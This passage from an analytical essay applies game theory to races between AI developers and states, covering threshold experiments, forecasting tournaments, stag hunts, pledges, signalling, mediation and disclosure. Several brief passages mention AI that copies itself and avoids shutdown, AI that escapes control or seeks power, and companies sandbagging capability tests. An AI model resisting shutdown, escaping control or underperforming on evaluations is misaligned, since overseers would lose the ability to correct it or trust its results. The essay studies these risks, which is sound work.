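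People can fail to cooperate even when they agree about what they don't know. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophic threshold, as countries might have to do with the climate. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

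Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how the amount of uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that a computer would draw it at random from a range around 150. Before buying chips, the players made nonbinding pledges about how much they would contribute.

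| Threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss.

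Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between these two rows. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide and the others have done their share, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, so each player would rather leave it to somebody else. The buyer breaks even when the range is 15.8 chips wide. Even a large scientific advance that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would not have kept the groups from failing.

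In real life, better information would also arrive partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. At first, players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the catastrophe. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to nearly zero, which he thinks is impossible.

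If this carries over to AI, finding out at what level of capability the danger begins matters more than finding out exactly how bad a disaster would be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay level with safety because they see exactly where it is. But the experiments used students and small sums, and everyone in a group had the same information. Developers are unsure where the danger begins and also disagree about it, which probably makes cooperation harder. The danger may also rise gradually, in which case research would find no threshold for developers to coordinate on.

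### Evidence that makes it worth acting alone

Sometimes the evidence of harm is so strong that a country gains by acting even if no other country does. The standard example is the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Around the time of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, US government analysts estimated that cutting them would prevent so many skin cancers that the United States would come out ahead even if it acted alone. In the two-company game, this is like having a *q* above 0.6.

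Evidence was not the only reason the treaty worked. Barrett and Dannenberg count its trade restrictions as a good example of the enforcement that countries need when fear of the harm does not deter them. It also mattered that a government did the calculation, because it counted the cancers its citizens would avoid. A company that sold CFCs would have had little reason to count them. Evidence about AI could have the same effect on a state if it showed that building advanced AI would probably harm the state's own people more than it helped them, even if rivals kept building.

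### How far forecasters moved each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried several times to learn why informed people disagree about AI. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, generalists with very good prediction records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

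Critics suspected that the two sides had not really engaged with each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. For eight weeks in 2023, they read, debated online and held calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well.

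The two groups still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

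Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

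The sceptics' expected change in opinion is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so someone who now says 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or more. She expects little change because she thinks alarming evidence is unlikely. If it came anyway, she might move a lot, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

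The sides also wanted different evidence, because they had different starting points. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, so little that happens before 2030 can settle their disagreement.

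We can't use past accuracy to decide whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is larger than it would be in a typical group of experts. In the institute's broader, regular survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI in general. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

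The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts about an AI disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about speed, and that part will be settled as AI develops, though perhaps late. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so by the time people learned that the higher estimate applied, such systems would already exist.

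People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is could still agree on what they would do if a test found something alarming. A sceptical company that thinks the test will almost certainly find nothing alarming would expect to give up little by promising to slow down if it does find something. A worried company would value that promise highly. Their disagreement therefore makes a deal easier to reach, though the sceptical company would have to keep its promise.

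### Differences in values and beliefs that suit the believer

Two companies can also agree about the danger and still want different things. Suppose both put *q* at 0.45. One has the payoffs from the original game and will slow if its rival does. The other thinks its rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, so it values winning alone at 95 instead of 80, and losing at only 5. It will race whatever its rival does, so both race. A better forecast can't help unless it raises *q* above about 0.47.

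People who disagree about the size of the risk can also support the same policy. Several of Rosenberg's sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as far too high, and one said it called for the same policy response as a 25% risk. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, avoiding a 0.12% risk of death, the sceptics' own figure, is worth $12,000 per person, or $3.6 trillion for 300 million people. A government that counted those lives could therefore justify a lot of caution. A company that counted only its own losses would race at 0.12%, so the dispute about numbers may matter less for governments than for companies.

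Some people may believe that AI is safe because the belief suits them. A founder who has talked himself into optimism has no private information to disclose, unlike a company that hides what it knows. In the two-company game, a company never gains from underestimating *q*, since the mistake can only make it race when it would have done better to slow. But a founder who wants the fame of being first may gain from it. Others may have an interest in believing that AI is dangerous, as David Sacks suggested when he called the pacing proposals regulatory capture.

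It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from people's interests. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as one possible reason why their participants moved so little, but they didn't test it. Motivated thinking also wouldn't make people impossible to persuade. Many had blamed belief in conspiracy theories on a wish to believe, but *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the belief durably weakened after people talked with an AI that offered evidence against their particular views. That result may not carry over to people with a lot of money at stake in AI, since few conspiracy theorists have a large financial interest in being right.

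Liability would be one way to test a company's optimism. If a company sincerely puts the chance of a $100 billion accident at one in a thousand, it should expect a promise to pay for the damage to cost only about $100 million on average. Making that promise would make its low estimate more believable, although a company that refuses may have other reasons, such as distrust of the courts. This can't work for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for them and there might be no survivors to compensate.

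## Waiting for a rival to slow down first

Suppose the companies come to agree that *q* is between 0.375 and 0.6, where the two-company game is a stag hunt. They can still end up racing, because each has to choose before it knows what the other will do.

At *q* = 0.4, a company does better to slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow is above 75%. Slowing is worth 50 if the rival slows and 12 if it races, while racing is worth 48 if the rival slows and 18 if it races. Compared with racing, a company that slows therefore gains 2 if its rival slows too and loses 6 if it doesn't. If *c* is the chance it gives to its rival slowing, slowing is better only when 2*c* is more than 6(1 − *c*), which means *c* has to be above 75%. At *q* = 0.5, the gain is 10 and the loss is 2.5, so *c* only has to be above 20%.

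| Danger from each racer (*q*) | Gain from slowing if the rival slows | Loss from slowing if the rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 94% |
| 0.40 | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 6 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 14 | 1.1 | 7% |

Evidence of danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust. If two companies each think the other has a 50% chance of slowing, both will race when the danger is 0.4 and both will slow when it is 0.5. Near the bottom of the zone, almost any doubt that the other will slow is enough to keep them racing.

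### Why willingness is not enough

At *q* = 0.4, a willing company will slow if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will too. So company A has to consider both whether B is willing and whether B is sure enough that A will slow, which depends on what B thinks A believes about B.

Suppose two companies each think there is an 80% chance that the other is willing to slow down. That is enough for a willing company to slow if it expects a willing rival to do the same. But if each thinks there is a 10% chance that a willing rival would race anyway because of its own doubts, the chance of the rival slowing falls to 72%. That is too low, so both race even if both are willing to slow.

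*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* explains that players often choose the equilibrium they both prefer, but that their shared preference alone gives neither of them a reason to do so. A's preference for slowing down together is a reason for A to slow down only if B will, and B is in the same position.

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) uses a classic example of two army divisions that will win if they attack together and lose badly if one attacks alone. However many messages the generals exchange, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived.

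Companies can coordinate without being certain of a fact or of what their rivals believe about it. *Beyond unison*, a paper about people making music together, draws on formal work about a condition weaker than common knowledge, in which everyone thinks a fact very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone else does, and so on. When "very likely" is close to certain, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

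### Experiments with public announcements

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) tested how much a public announcement matters. The study paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs with the other for a higher profit, which they got only if their partner also chose to work together.

Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports on four experiments with 1,033 people. Some players learned only that working together would pay more (private knowledge). Others also learned that their partner knew this, or that their partner knew that they knew (shared knowledge). For the last group, a loudspeaker announced it to everyone (common knowledge). In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas put the share who tried to cooperate at about 15%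 with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge.

If AI companies behaved like these players, private knowledge would not be enough for a slowdown at either *q* = 0.4 or *q* = 0.5, because the chance of the rival cooperating would be only 15%. Shared knowledge would be enough at 0.5, where a company needs 20% confidence that its rival will cooperate. At 0.4 it needs 75%, and only a public announcement would raise its confidence that high. The game was about hot dogs, so its percentages are no guide to those for AI, but the comparison suggests that publicity matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make slowing together worthwhile.

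People can also misjudge how much others know. De Freitas and colleagues described two neighbours who either saw a car crash together or learned about it in ways that left at least one unaware of what the other knew. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants said 63% of the time that an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" was justified. They still said so 23% of the time when only one neighbour knew that the other had seen the crash. Two executives who reach a private understanding could make the same mistake and believe it is firmer than it is.

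Common knowledge isn't always best, though. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) had pairs play thirteen rounds of a coordination game and advised them to choose the option that supported the best joint outcome. The advice helped even when each player merely knew it. Under some conditions, to the researchers' surprise, pairs coordinated more often when each player knew that the other knew the advice than when it was common knowledge. So private diplomacy may sometimes be enough, at least where the parties interact repeatedly and can see the results.

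### Two firms that stop for good

In these experiments, both players choose at the same time, but a company can also stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such a pause is so hard to arrange.

Unlike in their speed-choice model, where firms could slow down and speed up again, each firm here develops at full speed until it stops for good. The leading firm still determines the danger, which now comes only from developing AI, not from using it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

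If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from getting ahead of a rival that has stopped level with it. If both firms reach that point and one stops, the other will see this and stop too. The first firm therefore has no reason to fear that its rival will pull ahead, so it prefers stopping there to racing on.

The race may still go further than the firms would like. Suppose the hazard rises as technology advances, and profits have the same form as in the speed-choice model, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25. If one firm advances alone, its profit grows at a rate of 0.5, so the race ends when the hazard reaches 0.5. But when both advance, each firm's profit grows at only 0.25, so both would have preferred to stop when the hazard was 0.25. Seeing each other perfectly ensures that the firms stop once the hazard reaches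 0.5, but not that they stop at the best point. If the hazard never reaches 0.5, the race doesn't end.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose one firm stops and its rival learns of this only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from its rival's development.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with the same *α* and *β*, a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. If we measure time in years, a race lasts one year on average before disaster. Each firm's payoff, in units of its current yearly profit, is 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. The payoff from stopping first is between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly the rival learns that the firm has stopped.

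In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. Each firm expects its rival to keep racing until it learns of a stop, and thinks that would take too long for stopping first to be worthwhile, so both keep racing. Both stopping at once is also an equilibrium, but nothing forces them into it.

The cutoff of fifteen years is a very long delay when a race lasts one year on average. With that delay, a disaster would strike before the news arrived about 94% of the time, but stopping first would still be as good as racing because the firms are so patient that even a small chance of lasting peace is worth a lot to them. With a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the cutoff would drop to a year and a half.

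When news travels faster than the cutoff, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may keep racing for a while first. Each would rather stop second, because the firm that stops later ends up with better technology. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. It is short if news travels fast, because stopping second then brings only a small lead, while every extra moment of racing puts everything at risk.

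### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm knows that the other is rational, meaning that it will stop when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. A founder who is determined to be first whatever the consequences, or who can't believe that AI is dangerous, would look like this type to a rival.

When the average delay is two years, the example has three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational.

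- Below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms can either stop together at once or race forever. Neither is willing to go first.
- Above 17.4%, a firm gains by going first if its rival would otherwise be too likely to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance is limited. At 50% trust, it is at most 4.4%.

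Full information would end the coordination failure in the first zone. If two rational firms knew each other's type and saw each other's moves without delay, both would stop immediately. Better forecasts of the hazard wouldn't help, because the firms already know the hazard.

The thresholds are low because the example makes peace worth more than eight times as much as a race. With a discount rate of 1, stopping together would require 34% trust, and going first with a two-year delay would not be worthwhile at any level of trust.

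Faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes it harder for two firms to stop together, but it helps a firm that stops first. If both firms are supposed to stop on a known date, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. A firm loses less by waiting when confirmation comes sooner, so firms need more trust to stop together. If one firm stops first, faster news leads a rational rival to follow it sooner.

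| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

If two firms each put the chance that the other is rational at 8.3%, they can stop together when it takes four years to confirm that a rival has stopped. If the delay is two years, they can't, because waiting for confirmation is now too attractive and going first is still too risky, so they race until disaster. If the delay is six months, going first becomes worthwhile, and early stopping is possible again.

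This is a reason, though not a strong one, to prefer a large improvement in monitoring to a small one. In the example, the reversal happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never leaves racing as the only equilibrium.

Real companies can also resume development after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could keep a race going past the usual stopping point, or help the firms stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a technology is safe once development ends. If existing systems stay dangerous after development ends, a firm gives up less safety by racing on, and a hazard that is high but no longer rising can't stop the race. A uniformly higher hazard would then prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

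### Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt

States might have the same problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race. If the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would gain a decisive military advantage, states that know this have a reason to race.

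But the same assumptions make racing very dangerous. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy might attack before the project is finished. AI strong enough to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if it got out of control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to.

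In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their reasoning implies that a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice even against a racer.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

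The 11% depends almost entirely on how bad it is to win alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need 50% confidence, and if it got 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples gives a much higher threshold. In it, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, the United States does better by building, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. Adding the risks of war and a domestic takeover would lower that threshold, but Katzke and Futerman don't make the estimates needed to calculate by how much.

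Others describe such races as prisoner's dilemmas. Abraham, Kavner and Moon do so in the title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In its scenario about autonomous weapons, a state does best if it accelerates while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman deny that this is true for superintelligence.

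A government might also reject their premises. A government that expects superintelligence to bring rapid economic growth, and expects to keep control of it, has less to fear from winning alone. Its leaders may not mind a concentration of power if they would hold that power. And companies have commercial reasons to keep improving AI, so a country could drift towards superintelligence without its government deciding to race.

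Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states might trust each other if both could show they were reliably rational. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that a lot depends on whether they can. If each state thinks the other may be determined to win whatever the consequences, they may race even though both would rather not.

Cooperation may be easier on smaller matters. A Fortune (2026) commentary also calls competition between the two countries a stag hunt, but the benefits it describes include trade and avoiding mistakes, such as one side escalating because it overestimates the threat from the other. The two countries could pursue these benefits while still racing to build better AI.

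### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Companies that are afraid of slowing down alone could sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed. At *q* = 0.5, a company that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, because it can still race and get 12.5. If the rival also signs and both keep their word, each gets 50. So a company can sign without being 20% sure that its rival will slow down, or 75% sure at *q* = 0.4. If they sign publicly, each company also learns that its rival is willing to slow down, and that its rival knows the same about it.

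The companies still need to trust each other to keep the pledge. A signature is weak evidence that a company will keep it, because every company wants its rival to slow, whatever it plans to do itself. At *q* = 0.5, a company that intends to race gets 40 if its rival slows and 12.5 if it doesn't, so it would gladly sign a pledge it meant to break.

A penalty for breaking the pledge would help, and in a stag hunt a small one can be enough. At *q* = 0.5, a penalty of more than 2.5 makes slowing the best choice even if the rival races, and at *q* = 0.4 it has to be more than 6. A company that publicly breaks its word might lose that much in staff and customers. In the prisoner's dilemma at *q* = 0.2, both companies would still want everyone to sign, but each would then gain 14 by racing while the other slowed. The penalty has to be more than 14 before each can rely on the other to slow, and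 more than 16 to keep a company from racing when it expects its rival to race.

Katzke and Futerman regard a public statement as a weak commitment because whoever breaks it loses only credibility and perhaps some social standing. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. A conditional pledge without enforcement can therefore lead companies to cooperate in a stag hunt if they trust each other enough, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

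With many companies, the number that must sign also matters. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of refusing. A pledge that needs all ten takes effect only about 11% of the time. A pledge that needs at least eight takes effect about 68% of the time, but up to two companies may keep racing, and the others have to be willing to slow down anyway.

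## Hidden capabilities and resolve

Two companies that want to slow down together still have to agree on terms, such as how much computing power each may use. The terms a company will accept depend on how well it would do in an all-out race and how much it would mind the losses. Its rival can't see either. Private information of this kind, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, is Fearon's first explanation for war.

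### A demand that risks a contest

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a contest with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, so it expects 0.5 from a contest. A contest would cost B either 0.05 or 0.25. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. If B's cost is 0.05 (a tough B), it expects 0.35 from a contest and will let A have up to 0.65. If its cost is 0.25 (a soft B), it expects only 0.15 and will let A have up to 0.85.

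A names the share it wants, and B either accepts or fights.

| A's demand | Tough B | Soft B | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | Fights | Accepts | 0.675 |
| 0.65 or 0.85, once A knows B's cost | Accepts 0.65 | Accepts 0.85 | 0.75 |

If A asks for 0.85, it gets 0.85 half the time and fights for an expected 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.675. This beats a certain 0.65, so A asks for 0.85, and a contest follows half the time. The larger demand is the better choice given what A knows, so A hasn't made a mistake. A would make the smaller demand if it thought the chance of facing a tough B was above about 57%, or if fighting became dangerous enough to reduce what each side expects from it by more than 0.025.

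If A knew whether B was tough or soft, it would ask a tough B for 0.65 and a soft B for 0.85, and there would be no contest. A would gain 0.075 on average, but B would gain nothing. A makes the only offer and keeps the whole gain from avoiding a contest, so a tough B gets 0.35 and a soft B gets 0.15 whether or not A knows. B therefore has little reason to help A find out.

### Why A cannot simply ask

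A soft B gets 0.35 if A believes it is tough and 0.15 if A knows the truth. So B will say it is tough whether or not it is, and A learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon proves that in a more general version of the game, A demands the same share whatever B announces, provided that the announcement itself does not change either side's payoff and A does not choose its demand at random. The risk of war is then the same as if B had said nothing.

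B's strength can be private too. In another of Fearon's examples, two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both are certain they would win, each holds out for at least $80 and no division can satisfy them. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders could disagree like this only if they had different information. They could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide it so that the other can't prepare.

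Private information about resolve may matter more than private information about strength. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, though leaders very often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He suggests that leaders may disagree about strength more because wars are hard to predict than because each side keeps secrets.

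### What AI developers know about themselves

An AI company's strength depends partly on models it hasn't released. It might exaggerate how good they are to get a larger share of whatever a joint limit allows, or hide them to avoid alarming regulators and spurring on rivals. Computing power is harder to hide, because large data centres need a lot of land and electricity, but an outsider can't easily tell what the chips are used for.

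Algorithmic secrets are especially hard to disclose. A company may have found a way to get much more out of the same chips, but the most convincing proof would be to show its rivals the method, which would give away the advantage. Fearon makes the same point about war plans, arguing that a state that explains how it would win may no longer be able to win.

A company's willingness to accept risk corresponds to B's cost. The less a company minds the danger of racing, the more it can demand, so each has a reason to seem less worried than it is. When the head of an AI company warns the public about the danger, the warning weakens his bargaining position, which makes it somewhat more believable. It is less believable if he hopes it will lead to rules that hurt smaller competitors. A company may also refuse a good deal because it expects to negotiate again and doesn't want others to learn that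 it gives way. Fearon thinks states sometimes fight for this reason.

The same problem could arise between governments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that private information and commitment problems both raise the risk that states will fight before one of them builds superintelligence. It gives more weight to commitment problems, which better information alone can't solve.

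### Signals that a bluffer would not send

B can make its claim credible by doing something it would not do if it were bluffing. Fearon lists five common ways for states to do this: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would lose leaders support at home if they backed down.

An expensive signal is not necessarily convincing. Suppose that once A knows whether B is tough or soft, the two split the savings from peace evenly. A tough B then gets 0.425 and a soft B gets 0.325, so a soft B gains 0.1 by passing as tough. A tough B gains only 0.075 by proving it is tough, because it could otherwise fight and expect 0.35. If B tried to convince A just by spending money, a soft B would therefore be willing to spend more than a tough one.

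The signal has to hurt a bluffer more than it hurts a tough B, and the risk of a contest does this. Suppose B does something that has a 37% chance of setting off a contest. A soft B would expect about 0.323 from bluffing, slightly less than it would get by admitting that it is soft. A tough B minds a contest less and can expect about 0.40, so it sends the signal. A learns whether B is tough or soft, but contests still happen nearly one time in five. Fearon warns that costly signals generally do not remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

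An AI company could show that it is willing to race by starting an enormous training run, but this would add to the danger that an agreement is supposed to reduce. It is safer to signal a willingness to slow down, for example by delaying a run. A delay hurts a company more if it is determined to win, so a long enough delay can work as a signal. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause may be signals of this kind. But rivals may reasonably wonder whether a company that planned to race could have tolerated the same delay, or needed the time anyway.

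### Letting someone else look

If a trusted outsider can measure a company's capability, the company doesn't need to prove it by taking risks. Just having the option to be measured may be enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a standard result called unravelling. Suppose each company can ask a tester to confirm how capable its models are. The most capable company will do so, because its rivals would otherwise assume it was average. Its rivals can then infer that any company that stays silent is not the most capable, so the next most capable company has a reason to ask for a test too. This continues until rivals can infer a company's capability even if it stays silent.

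Unravelling can fail if tests are costly or if rivals can't tell whether a silent company was able to prove anything. It also works best when everyone wants to look strong, but an AI company may want to look strong to a rival and weak to a regulator, which makes its silence harder to interpret.

Measuring a company's hidden capabilities requires access to its unreleased models, tests it can't deliberately do badly on, and a tester both sides believe. Measurement can't reveal resolve, because no test shows how much danger a company's leaders would accept before giving way. It also shows what the company could do at the time of the test, not whether the company is keeping an agreement later.

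### A mediator who keeps secrets

A mediator can help even if it can't check what the two sides tell it. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, compared a mediator who can only recommend a settlement with an arbitrator who can impose one. In their model, the mediator does just as well, provided it can hear from each side in confidence before making a recommendation.

An example with invented numbers shows why confidence matters. Each side is either strong or weak, and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. Equal sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong side therefore expects 0.72 of the prize from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one. If it learns that its rival is weak, it will refuse any share below 0.72.

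Now suppose the mediator recommends an even split whenever both sides are strong, and sometimes when only one is. A strong side that hears this recommendation can't be sure whether its rival is weak. If it thinks the chance of that is at most about 31%, it expects no more than 0.5 from fighting and will accept. A weak rival then gets 0.5 instead of 0.28 or less. A weak side therefore loses less by admitting its weakness to the mediator, so it has less reason to bluff.

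The mediator can be a person, an institution or a piece of software, but both sides must trust it to keep what it hears secret and to follow the rule it announced. It must also be willing to let the talks fail sometimes, because a weak side would lose nothing by claiming to be strong if that claim never led to a contest. AI companies wouldn't have to give such a mediator their models or methods, which is an advantage over inspection. The harder part may be finding a mediator that rival governments both trust.

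### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

Inspection can reveal more than the two sides need to know. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could avoid war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The rival would attack if it knew the weak point, but it would not attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the rival thinks the country is probably weak, the two go to war.

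The same thing can happen with a tough B. A deal that splits the savings evenly gives it 0.425. If the inspection that makes this deal possible also exposes a weakness that A can exploit to reduce B's payoff by 0.1, B is left with 0.325 and would rather fight for 0.35. An AI company could likewise refuse an inspection that would prove its strength, because the inspection might also reveal its methods to its rival.

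In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side adopts a binding rule that depends on the other side's rule. B commits to let A inspect and then to accept the agreed deal, but only if A's rule commits A to disclose its own information, keep to the deal and not exploit the weakness. Otherwise, B reveals nothing and punishes A. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that rules like these can support any possible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which no side could do better without another doing worse.

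Each rule could wait forever for the other to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design computer programs that check each other but have a small chance of cooperating without checking, which breaks the loop. A dishonest program can exploit this, but only slightly.

All this requires each side to prove which rule it will follow, that it can't change the rule later, and that what it discloses is true. Showing a rival the code for its rule might also reveal the secret that the rule protects. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed system, where they would inspect each other and report only what their rules allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the system would delete its contents. They regard this as an ideal, because neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 could be that transparent or bind themselves that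 firmly.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) suggests that future AI systems might develop interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside an AI model, to make their commitments verifiable. His bargaining model leaves out private information. He expects real AI systems to have private information, but doesn't think this would much change which measures against conflict are most promising.

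### How knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk

In these examples, information helps because the two sides are trying to reach a deal. If no deal is possible, each side mainly uses the same information to judge how hard it needs to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that such information can make a disaster more likely.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability lies somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. An AI that works is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e*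 stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

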